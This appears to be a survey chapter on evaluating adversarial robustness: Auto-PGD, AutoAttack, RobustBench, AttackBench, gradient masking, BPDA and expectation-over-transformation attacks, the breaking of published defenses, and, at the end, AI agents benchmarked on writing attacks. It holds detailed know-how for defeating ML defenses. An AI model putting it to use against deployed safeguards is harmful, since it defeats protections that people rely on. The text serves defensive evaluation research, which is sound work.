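Multiplying every logit by the same constant greater than 1 makes a model more confident without changing its decisions, because the largest logit remains the largest. For example, if the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, that class has a probability of 0.867. The weight on its gradient is therefore −0.133, which is large enough for the attack to use. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 500, 300 and 100, and the second class now has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The single-precision numbers that most networks use go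 down only to about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as zero and the probability of the correct class as exactly 1. Every weight is then zero, and because the sign of zero is zero, PGD stays at its starting point.

A defender could produce this effect on purpose by scaling up the last layer's weights, but ordinary training can also produce it. Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 defense whose cross-entropy gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under an improved PGD that still used cross-entropy, so it looked almost fully robust. A different loss reduced the accuracy under attack to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant before running PGD with cross-entropy also made the attack much more effective.

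### Auto-PGD and a loss that ignores scale

Croce and Hein's *Auto-PGD* (APGD) addresses the step-size problem by adjusting the step during the attack. It starts with a large step, 2ε, to explore the permitted region. At set checkpoints, it either halves the step or leaves it unchanged. With a budget of 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, becoming more frequent as the search narrows.

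Auto-PGD halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds. The first is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. For example, at least 17 of the first 22 iterations must raise the loss for the step size to stay the same. The second is that the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then. The second condition catches an attack that cycles, raising the loss on most steps but losing those gains on the rest.

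Each time it halves the step size, Auto-PGD restarts from the point with the highest loss so far, because a smaller step is only useful near a good candidate. It also adds momentum by combining 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. On most of the other 11, the extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best. Those models probably mask their gradients, and steps that large amount to a partly informed random search.

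The loss needs a separate remedy. An older alternative to cross-entropy is the *margin loss*, the highest wrong logit minus the right one. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and it doesn't flatten out when the model is confident. However, it still grows and shrinks with the logits, so extreme scaling can in principle cause trouble. Croce and Hein's *difference-of-logits-ratio* (DLR) loss removes the scale by dividing by another difference of logits:

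$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\max_{j\neq y}z_j-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1 the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model is right and is positive when it is wrong. The formula needs at least three classes, so it does not apply to a two-class problem such as spam filtering.

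Across the 43 models, average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. DLR's main advantage over the margin loss is reliability, which the averages don't show. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

### AutoAttack

No step-size rule or loss can help when gradients carry no useful information. Croce and Hein therefore combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two attacks that work differently, and called the set *AutoAttack*. They tested it on 49 deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. The table shows how often each attack alone found a lower robust accuracy than the defense's paper had reported, and the largest gap on any one model between its result and the best of the four.

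| Part | How it searches | Fixed settings | Lower than reported | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Any wrong class, cross-entropy loss | 100 iterations | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | One chosen wrong class at a time, DLR loss | 9 classes, 100 iterations each | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | Smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen class | 9 classes, 100 iterations each | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
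| Square Attack | Random changes, no gradients | 5,000 queries | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

APGD-CE is the quickest attack and lowers the model's confidence in the right class. The lower confidence helps against randomized defenses, where an image that barely crosses the boundary may be classified correctly on the next run. Targeted APGD-DLR is the most effective attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It uses a version of the DLR loss that compares the right class with one chosen target. It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which is every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet.

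Targeted attacks can find errors that untargeted ones miss, even when any wrong label counts as a success. An untargeted attack tends to push the input toward whichever class currently ranks second, which may not lead to a misclassification. On the CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, targeting lowered the robust accuracy measured with the DLR loss in 35 of 36 cases, in one of them from 48.41% to 35.93%. On most of the MNIST models, the untargeted version did better.

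FAB (fast adaptive boundary) is a minimum-distance attack that, like DeepFool, approximates the decision boundary as flat near the current point. It often works on models with some gradient masking. Square Attack changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change if it raises the loss. Because it needs only the model's scores, it works when gradients are useless. It can also rival gradient attacks on ordinary models. *Square Attack* (2019) reports a result within 0.12 points of the best white-box attack on Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack was the strongest of the component attacks on nearly all the MNIST models.

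AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. This often gives a lower accuracy than the best single attack, because different attacks break different images. One CIFAR-10 defense kept 33.61% accuracy under targeted APGD-DLR and 31.19% under targeted FAB, but 29.35% under all four. The gain is largest where gradients are unreliable. Another defense, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each network layer, so its output jumps as the input changes. FAB broke none of the images that the network had classified correctly, leaving accuracy at 79.28%. APGD-CE reduced it to 39.99%, targeted APGD-DLR to 32.34% and Square Attack to 20.44%.

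The last two parts, FAB and Square Attack, may add nothing on a well-behaved model. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports that they broke no images that the two Auto-PGD attacks had not already broken. They are still worth running because the evaluator cannot know in advance whether a model is well behaved, and if they find nothing new, that is mild evidence against gradient masking.

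### What a standard attack revealed

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on over 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. One CIFAR-10 defense had a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to zero, while APGD-CE alone gave 89.48%. For the one model where AutoAttack did not find a lower accuracy, its result was 0.03 points higher than the reported figure, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein also modified AutoAttack to average over the randomness in randomized defenses, and it found lower accuracy than reported in all nine tests.

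Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not gaps of 30 points. Croce and Hein observed that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could go wrong, because the attacks still needed tuning for each defense. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense, not as the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack has since become the field's usual test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses it because its settings are fixed and its attacks are varied. RobustBench, the leaderboard built around AutoAttack, publishes each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has produced. It invites attacks designed for particular defenses, partly to stop designers from tuning their models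 to survive AutoAttack alone. It also flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard at ℓ∞ 8/255 now lists 98 defended models and one undefended one. Its newest entries date from 2024. The top model has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 44.04% for the entry from Madry and colleagues. The model with the highest AutoAttack score, 75.28%, is only second, because a modified Auto-PGD lowered its score to 73.10%. For the great majority of models the two columns are identical or within about a tenth of a point. A few differ much more:

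| CIFAR-10 defense | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse added to a 2023 model | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with a substitute for the added component's gradient |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Adversarial examples made on the model it was built from |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | One run of APGD-CE and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

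All three defenses contain an unusual component that interferes with gradients. AutoAttack's figure is therefore close to the best known figure for conventional adversarially trained networks, but much less reliable for other designs. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, shows the same pattern on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists one MeanSparse model at 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the strongest known attack. On ImageNet at 4/255, the leading model in Bunzel's survey also uses MeanSparse. Its 62.12% was measured with AutoAttack, so it may well be too high.

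### When the same attack gives different answers

Most evaluators take attacks from public libraries rather than writing their own, and implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measured these differences by testing 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six libraries and the attacks' original code, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. It reports 815 experiments, but its breakdown of 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet adds up to 650.

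AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 queries per image. Once an attack exceeds this limit, it receives only correct predictions and zero gradients. AttackBench also records the best adversarial example each attack finds, because some implementations return the last point they visited even if an earlier one was better. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget ε, it repeats the attack at different values of ε to find the smallest one that works.

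To score an attack, AttackBench first builds an ideal one for each model by taking, for every image, the smallest perturbation that any implementation found. It then compares the areas under the two robustness curves:

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-A_{\text{best}}}$$

Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy, ε₀ is the perturbation size at which the ideal attack breaks every image, and each A is the area under a robustness curve up to ε₀. The area for an attack that never succeeds is ρε₀. If ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, this area is 9. If the ideal attack leaves an area of 3 and the tested attack leaves 4, the tested attack's optimality is (9 − 4)/(9 − 3), or 83%. The final score is the average optimality over all the models for a dataset. A score of 100% would mean that no attack in the collection did better on any image, but a smaller successful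 perturbation might still exist.

On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, the original version of Auto-PGD had an optimality score of 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library, scored about 26%. The ART version still fooled the models on 98.8% of images, but with much larger perturbations than necessary.

Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of five random restarts, where the original uses one. Under a cap of 2,000 queries, the extra restarts at each ε used up the budget before the search reached smaller values. The 26% therefore reflects a default poorly suited to this test. In an evaluation at a single ε with no query cap, five restarts would normally make the attack stronger.

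On ImageNet under ℓ∞, Auto-PGD scored 97% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in its original code, possibly because AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original uses cross-entropy. The two versions performed similarly on CIFAR-10, so testing only on that dataset would not have revealed the gap. Some implementations of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack also waste queries by computing two gradients separately when one backward pass would do, which leaves them fewer iterations.

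Other problems were bugs. The original code for one attack crashed unless every image in a batch started out misclassified, and a version of DeepFool crashed on certain labels. A crash at least alerts the user, but the detailed results show that the TorchAttacks library's version of Auto-PGD could fail without crashing. When it ran under ℓ2 on batches of 128 images, AttackBench recorded one forward pass and no backward passes, so the attack never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended CIFAR-10 network was 5.2%, which is the share of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. A user who trusted this result would have concluded that an undefended network was robust. The same version was among the best implementations, with a score of 98.5%, when it ran under ℓ∞ on one image at a time.

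### Is there one strongest attack?

In 2017, Madry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. Because the runs ended at very different points but with nearly the same loss, they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and called PGD the "ultimate" first-order adversary.

The conjecture held up fairly well for their own networks. AutoAttack lowered their MNIST result from 89.62% to 88.50% and their CIFAR-10 result from 47.04% to 44.04%. But the experiment only showed that PGD is good at raising cross-entropy on the networks they studied, not that cross-entropy is the right loss to maximize. It was clearly the wrong loss for the defense with vanishing gradients.

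Papers have repeatedly reported a new strongest single attack. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) reports that its attack, GAMA-PGD, was stronger than each of AutoAttack's four parts. This does not make it stronger than the four combined. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Probability Margin Attack, which consistently beat earlier single attacks on 29 leading RobustBench models. Its loss is the highest wrong-class probability minus the probability of the right class.

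That loss depends on probabilities, so scaling up the logits defeats it, as it does cross-entropy. The tests on leading models could not expose this weakness. With logits of 500, 300 and 100, the stored probabilities are 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, and no small change to the image alters them. Unless the attacker rescales the logits first, the strongest single attack on 29 well-behaved models would fail completely on a model that is easy to attack with DLR.

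The AttackBench results are the clearest evidence that no single attack is always best. On CIFAR-10, a different attack ranked first under each of the four norms, and none scored 100%. The order also changed with the model under a single norm. Under ℓ∞, AdvLib's version of FAB scored 96.6% and 98.4% on two defended CIFAR-10 models, but 0.6% on k-Winners-Take-All. Under ℓ1, the ALMA attack scored 97% on the undefended network but 17% on k-Winners-Take-All.

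Some attacks are still more likely to work well than others. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) names Auto-PGD among a small group of attacks that performed well on both datasets. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, which supports Croce and Hein's diagnosis of PGD. But an evaluator cannot infer from an average over four or five models which attack will work best on another model, especially one with a new kind of defense. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) starts from the same premise, and its sets of complementary attacks match or exceed AutoAttack on most of the defenses tested.

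### What to run

For an image classifier under ℓ∞ or ℓ2, a sensible minimum is the full AutoAttack, with an image counted as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Dropping any of them to save time is risky, because APGD-CE alone would have missed the worst failures of 2020, and only Square Attack came close to the true robust accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All. A different set of attacks should keep the same variety, with at least two losses, both untargeted and targeted runs, and one attack that uses no gradients. On ImageNet, adding more target classes than the standard nine is worthwhile.

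Restarts are the next use for extra compute, particularly when the attacks give different results. On k-Winners-Take-All, Croce and Hein doubled Square Attack's query limit and ran it with ten restarts, and accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0%, though they measured the second figure on only 500 images. On a conventional adversarially trained network, extra restarts usually lower accuracy much less.

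The evaluator should also test the attack code before trusting it, most easily by running it on an undefended network. At ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞, RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 0.0% for an undefended CIFAR-10 network, so code that leaves such a network with much more than that is faulty or badly configured. Counting forward and backward passes would have exposed the TorchAttacks problem immediately, as would running a few images singly and comparing the results with the batched ones. Running a second library's version of the same attack on a few hundred images from the evaluation dataset also helps. If the two robust accuracies differ by more than a percentage point or two, the loss function and the number of restarts are the first settings to compare.

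## Adapting the attack to the defense

AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and a defense can stop a fixed attack without removing any adversarial examples. The same thing can happen with ciphers. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so HELLO becomes URYYB, and a simple program can decode it by shifting every letter back by 13. If a designer responds by shifting letters by 14 instead, HELLO becomes VSZZC, which the program decodes as IFMMP. The new cipher defeats the only existing attack, but anyone who knows how it works can break it by changing the program's shift from 13 to 14.

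An *adaptive attack* is designed to defeat a particular defense, using knowledge of that defense. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), the attacker should start once the defense is final, and only the threat model should restrict the attack. If the designers then change the defense, they need a new adaptive attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains the need for adaptive attacks with an informal theorem: for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. A standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack is therefore the minimum test, and a claim of robustness should rest on the adaptive attack.

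### How defenses hide their gradients

When a fragile defense survives a strong standard attack, the usual cause is gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of it.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because part of the defense has no useful derivative. For example, thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the encoding unchanged, but raising it to 0.71 flips a digit. The gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Rounding errors can also shatter gradients unintentionally.

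*Stochastic gradients* come from defenses that make random choices each time they run, such as resizing the image by a random amount. The gradient from one run reflects that run's choices, and later runs will make different ones.

*Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from defenses that process the input in a long loop. A gradient that shrinks by a fifth at each of 100 steps reaches the input at 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, of its original size, while one that grows by a fifth at each step ends up about 80 million times larger.

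Gradient masking often leaves signs in the results, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that checking for the five usual signs is not a conclusive test.

### Approximating the backward pass

The standard answer to shattered gradients is *backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA). Take the earlier classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂, which gives the input (1, 0.5) a score of 5, and add a defense that rounds each value to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to either value now leaves the score at 5, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot move. BPDA works as follows:

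1. Run the real defense forwards, with the rounding, and compute the loss.
2. On the way back, treat the rounding as if it had returned its input unchanged. The gradient of the score is then (3, 4).
3. Move the input one step in the direction this gradient indicates, and repeat.

With ε = 0.8, the attack reaches (0.2, −0.3). Rounding does not change this point, and its score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the label has changed.

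The substitution should be made only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also made it on the forward pass, the attack became many times weaker on one defense and useless on another. BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because its gradients are slightly inaccurate even when the method works.

It makes sense to treat a component as if it did nothing only if its output stays close to its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this holds for blurring and JPEG compression but not for diffusion-based purifiers, which substantially alter even clean images. In such cases the attacker needs a better substitute. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden jump with a gradual ramp.

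### Averaging over randomness

Against a randomized defense, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a technique called *expectation over transformation* (EOT). If r stands for the random choices, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x),y\big)$$

Suppose the true slope for one pixel is 0.1, and each run adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single run gives the right sign 54% of the time, the average of 100 runs 84%, and the average of 400 runs 98%.

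One ImageNet defense applied random resizing and random zero-padding to each image. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of these patterns and dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". The defense kept 32.8% accuracy in their strongest test. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0.0% by averaging over fresh patterns at every step of the attack, even though they counted an image as broken only if the model misclassified it in all ten runs.

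When a defense averages a network's outputs, the attack has to include that averaging. Mixup inference, for example, blends the input with other images and averages the outputs. The original evaluation ran PGD several times and averaged the final perturbations, but averaging perturbations that fail individually usually produces another that fails. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the blending at every step. This lowered accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network scored without blending.

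### Getting past a long loop

BPDA can sometimes skip a defense's preprocessing when computing gradients. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more probable ones before classifying it, and the paper considered an attack through the whole process impractical. Athalye and colleagues ran the preprocessing on the forward pass, treated it as the identity function on the backward pass, and reduced accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%.

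The attacker can instead search only among images that the purifier doesn't change. To do this, the attacker writes the image as x = h(z), choosing h so that the purifier returns h(z) unaltered, and then adjusts z. The attack no longer needs the purifier's gradient. This worked in principle against Defense-GAN, which replaces an MNIST image with the nearest one that its image generator can produce. Adversarial examples exist among the generator's own outputs, and a perfect purifier would leave them unchanged. The real purifier altered them, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded on only 45% of images.

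### Fooling a detector as well

When a defense includes a detector, the attacker must alter the image so that it is misclassified and also evades the detector. Standard attacks optimize only for misclassification, and their adversarial examples often have odd features that a detector can detect.

One detector that Tramèr and colleagues studied adds random noise to the input and measures how much the predicted class's lead over the other classes shrinks. A normal image might lead by 5 points before the noise and 4.5 after, a drop of 0.5. PGD produces high-confidence adversarial examples, so one might lead by 20 before the noise and 12 after, a drop of 8. A minimum-distance attack stops just past the decision boundary, so its example might lead by 0.1 before the noise and trail by 3 after, a drop of 3.1. A threshold of 2 would flag both adversarial examples. The detector's designers reported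 detecting 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

An adversarial example with ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise would get through. Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose a clean image xₜ from another class and made the altered image imitate its logits z, by minimizing

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of its images. When the attack also averaged its loss over the noise, the detector caught none. The defense's designers had tried averaging too, but they used PGD's usual loss, which still drove the confidence to abnormal levels.

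A loss for this purpose should be *consistent*, meaning that a higher value always gives a stronger attack. In another defense, each class had its own detector, and the label was the class whose detector gave the highest score. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes. But if the right class scores 4 and the best wrong class scores 2, a perturbation that adds 2 to every score raises this loss from 2 to 4 without changing the label. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn, raising its score relative to the highest until that class had the highest score. Accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images.

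### Nine defenses in 2018

Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA while re-testing the defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, leaving out those with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Of the nine that remained, seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly, always within the threat model that the designers had chosen. These are the cases with a clear before and after:

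| Defense | Dataset | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Best of five image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

The two defenses that kept their claimed robustness both used adversarial training. The network from Madry and colleagues had 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and a variant had 15% at ε = 0.015. Ranking the conference's nine defenses by reported accuracy would have put thermometer encoding with adversarial training, at 80%, well above plain adversarial training, which turned out to be more robust.

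### Thirteen more in 2020

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive attack by their own designers. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen from leading conferences to cover a variety of ideas, and reported every one they picked. All thirteen proved weaker than claimed. Six of the results on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255 unless stated, show what had gone wrong:

| Defense | Main weakness of the original attack | Reported accuracy | Final accuracy |
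|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Followed gradients that the defense had made useless | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Unstable arithmetic hid the gradient | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (ε = 0.01) | Stopped after ten iterations | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | Did not average over randomness | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup inference | Averaged finished perturbations | about 57% | 43.9% |
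| One detector per class | Loss could rise without causing an error | 55% | 37% |

None of this required a new technique. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that defeated an earlier defense, without asking whether it suited theirs, so it was in effect another fixed attack. Others had built attacks too complicated to debug. For example, one team combined four losses to get past a detector that rejected images if they were too sensitive to noise or too far from the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to make a high-confidence adversarial example, then searched along the line back to the original image for a point that passed both checks. This reduced accuracy to 0% without triggering the detector.

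Several defenses made adversarial training less effective. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs them, ended at 32% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network over 40%. Thermometer encoding had shown the same pattern in 2018. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak for the network to learn to resist stronger ones.

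The final accuracies are still upper bounds, and they don't prove that the ideas behind the defenses are worthless. ME-Net's classifier kept about 10% accuracy when Tramèr and colleagues attacked it directly, without the pixel deletion. That is low, but surprisingly high for a network with no adversarial training.

### One attack from start to finish

k-Winners-Take-All makes a good worked example because its designers masked the gradients on purpose, by making the network's output jump as the input changes. They reported 13.1% accuracy for an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 50.0% with adversarial training.

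Tramèr and colleagues first read the defense's paper to look for gaps in its tests. The defense's designers had assumed that gradient attacks are always stronger than black-box attacks, which is false when the gradient is useless. Their only black-box test used adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network. Such examples often fail to transfer, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally. The designers also ran their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts.

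The simplest explanation was that PGD had run for too few steps, so Tramèr and colleagues ran it for 400. The loss fluctuated wildly instead of climbing, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance, so adding more steps would not help.

They then plotted the loss, measured as the gap between the correct logit and the largest incorrect one, along a random direction from a clean image. The plot showed a series of plateaus with sudden jumps between them, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient reflects only the slope of the plateau at the current input. For example, if the loss falls by 0.1 across each plateau, which is 0.01 wide, and then jumps up by 1, the gradient is −10, so an attack that follows it turns back, even though the average slope over many plateaus is +90.

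**The hypothesis.** If the jumps were the problem, an attack that estimated the slope over a wider area should succeed.

In their final attack, Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around the current image at each step, using 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

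AutoAttack had found the same weakness but not its full extent, leaving a k-Winners-Take-All network with about 20% accuracy. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported that the defense was poor, but missed that it removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training.

### Diffusion purification and faulty gradients

Similar mistakes recurred in more elaborate form with diffusion-based purification. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise in many small steps. The defense adds enough random noise to the input to drown out the perturbation, uses the model to clean the image, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure is the best-known version. GDMP is another, which also steers the cleaning towards the original input.

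According to *DiffAttack* (2023), AutoAttack fails on diffusion-based purification defenses because they combine randomness with a very long loop, and storing the whole loop to compute its gradient takes more memory than most evaluators have. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that plain PGD with averaged gradients did better than AutoAttack. *ADBM* (2024) said the adaptive tests of DiffPure were still insufficient, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reported that DiffPure and GDMP were both less robust than first claimed when attacked with exact, averaged gradients.

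Those exact gradients relied on checkpointing, which saves only the image after each cleaning step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in all the earlier implementations. In some, a rounding difference probably made the backward pass run the model at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. None followed the gradient through GDMP's guidance. Many averaged too few random runs, because the standard tools process them one at a time.

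Correcting these faults while keeping the original test procedure lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 62.11% to 48.05% and GDMP's from 24.53% to 19.53%, with only ten attack steps. Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images, so DiffPure's 14-point drop is well outside sampling error, but GDMP's 5-point drop may not be.

The original procedure had its own flaw, which Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had also pointed out. It purified each finished adversarial example once and recorded the label. If an image fools the defense in 20% of runs, it passes a single run 80% of the time but survives ten runs only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. An attacker who can resubmit the image will soon succeed. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when one error in ten runs counts as a failure, and when the defense takes a majority vote over the ten:

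| Defense | One error in ten, earlier gradients | One error in ten, corrected gradients | Majority vote, corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | 31.05% | 7.03% | 16.8% |

The earlier gradients were tested with PGD and the corrected ones with AutoAttack, so part of the drop between the first two columns may come from the change of attack. Whether to count one error in ten tries as a failure or to take a majority vote depends on the threat model. Any randomized defense will eventually fail if the attacker has unlimited tries, but counting one error in ten is fair only if the attacker can try again. With a majority vote, DiffPure keeps a substantial part of its robustness and scores not far below the 44% of the adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues.

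MimicDiffusion's accuracy fell the most. It builds its output entirely from noise and uses the input only to steer the process, so gradients can reach the input only through the steering. The designers' code did not propagate gradients through it, and they reported 92.67% accuracy. With that path restored, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 runs, and 2.73% when a single error counted as failure.

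Kassis and colleagues also argue that special attacks on purification are unnecessary once the gradients are right, but their evidence is mixed. With corrected gradients, the DiffHammer attack did worse than the standard one on GDMP under a majority vote, leaving robust accuracy at 25.39% rather than 16.8%. On DiffPure, it did better when one error in ten was enough for the attack to succeed, leaving 10.16% rather than 17.19%. They attribute such differences to noise, but the DiffPure gap is 18 of 256 images.

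Finally, Kassis and colleagues tried smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, which the added noise does not easily mask. These left DiffPure and GDMP with at most 3.13% accuracy, even under a majority vote. The attack limits the change to the image by a perceptual measure, not a norm, so it does not refute a claim about ℓ∞ 8/255. *TARO* (2026) confirms that standard diffusion purifiers fall to 0.0% accuracy under this attack and reports that its own new purifier holds up much better. Given the history of this field, designers' tests of their own purifier deserve some caution until outsiders have attacked it.

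### Cost, skill and comparison

Adaptive attacks can take a lot of compute. The one on k-Winners-Take-All evaluated the network about 2 million times per image, 400 times the query limit of Square Attack within AutoAttack. Adaptive attacks also follow no standard, so if one team reduces a defense to 37% accuracy and another reduces a different defense to 44%, the gap may reflect differences between the teams rather than the defenses. And they depend on skill, which even specialists can lack, as the repeated errors with diffusion gradients show.

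These are good reasons to rank defenses by standard attacks instead of adaptive ones, but weak reasons to leave the adaptive attack out. A real attacker is not bound by the tester's budget, and Athalye and colleagues point out that a defense is not more robust just because finding an adversarial example takes ten seconds instead of one. The skill an attack required also doesn't matter once it has succeeded.

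Skill matters when an attack fails, because the failure may be due more to the attacker than to the defense. Tramèr and colleagues therefore gave reasons for trusting their result on the detectors they could not defeat completely. The models were simple and showed no sign of masking, and doubling the steps to 200 with ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. An evaluator whose adaptive attack fails should offer the same kind of evidence.

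### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but they had in mind fixed tools such as AutoAttack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) recounts that the best way to attack most image defenses was for a person to write and run custom code. (Defenses for language models are a separate problem, where human experts were still finding attacks that automated methods missed.) An AI agent, a language model that can run programs and act on the results, can also write code for a particular defense.

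*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents adapt attacks to defenses. It includes 51 implementations of published defenses from 46 papers, chosen after discarding many whose public code would not run. It also includes 24 defenses from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyze. The agent receives the defense's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual ℓ∞ limits. It succeeds if accuracy falls below half its clean value, which is a looser standard than finding the worst case.

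The agent had to get each defense running, make it differentiable, take one FGSM step, and extend that to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the published code in the first tests, completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defenses, respectively. The mundane failures included the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, none of which any model broke. A more central failure was that the agent never worked out how to repair a gradient that existed but gave no useful direction, a skill the 2018 and 2020 studies had relied on.

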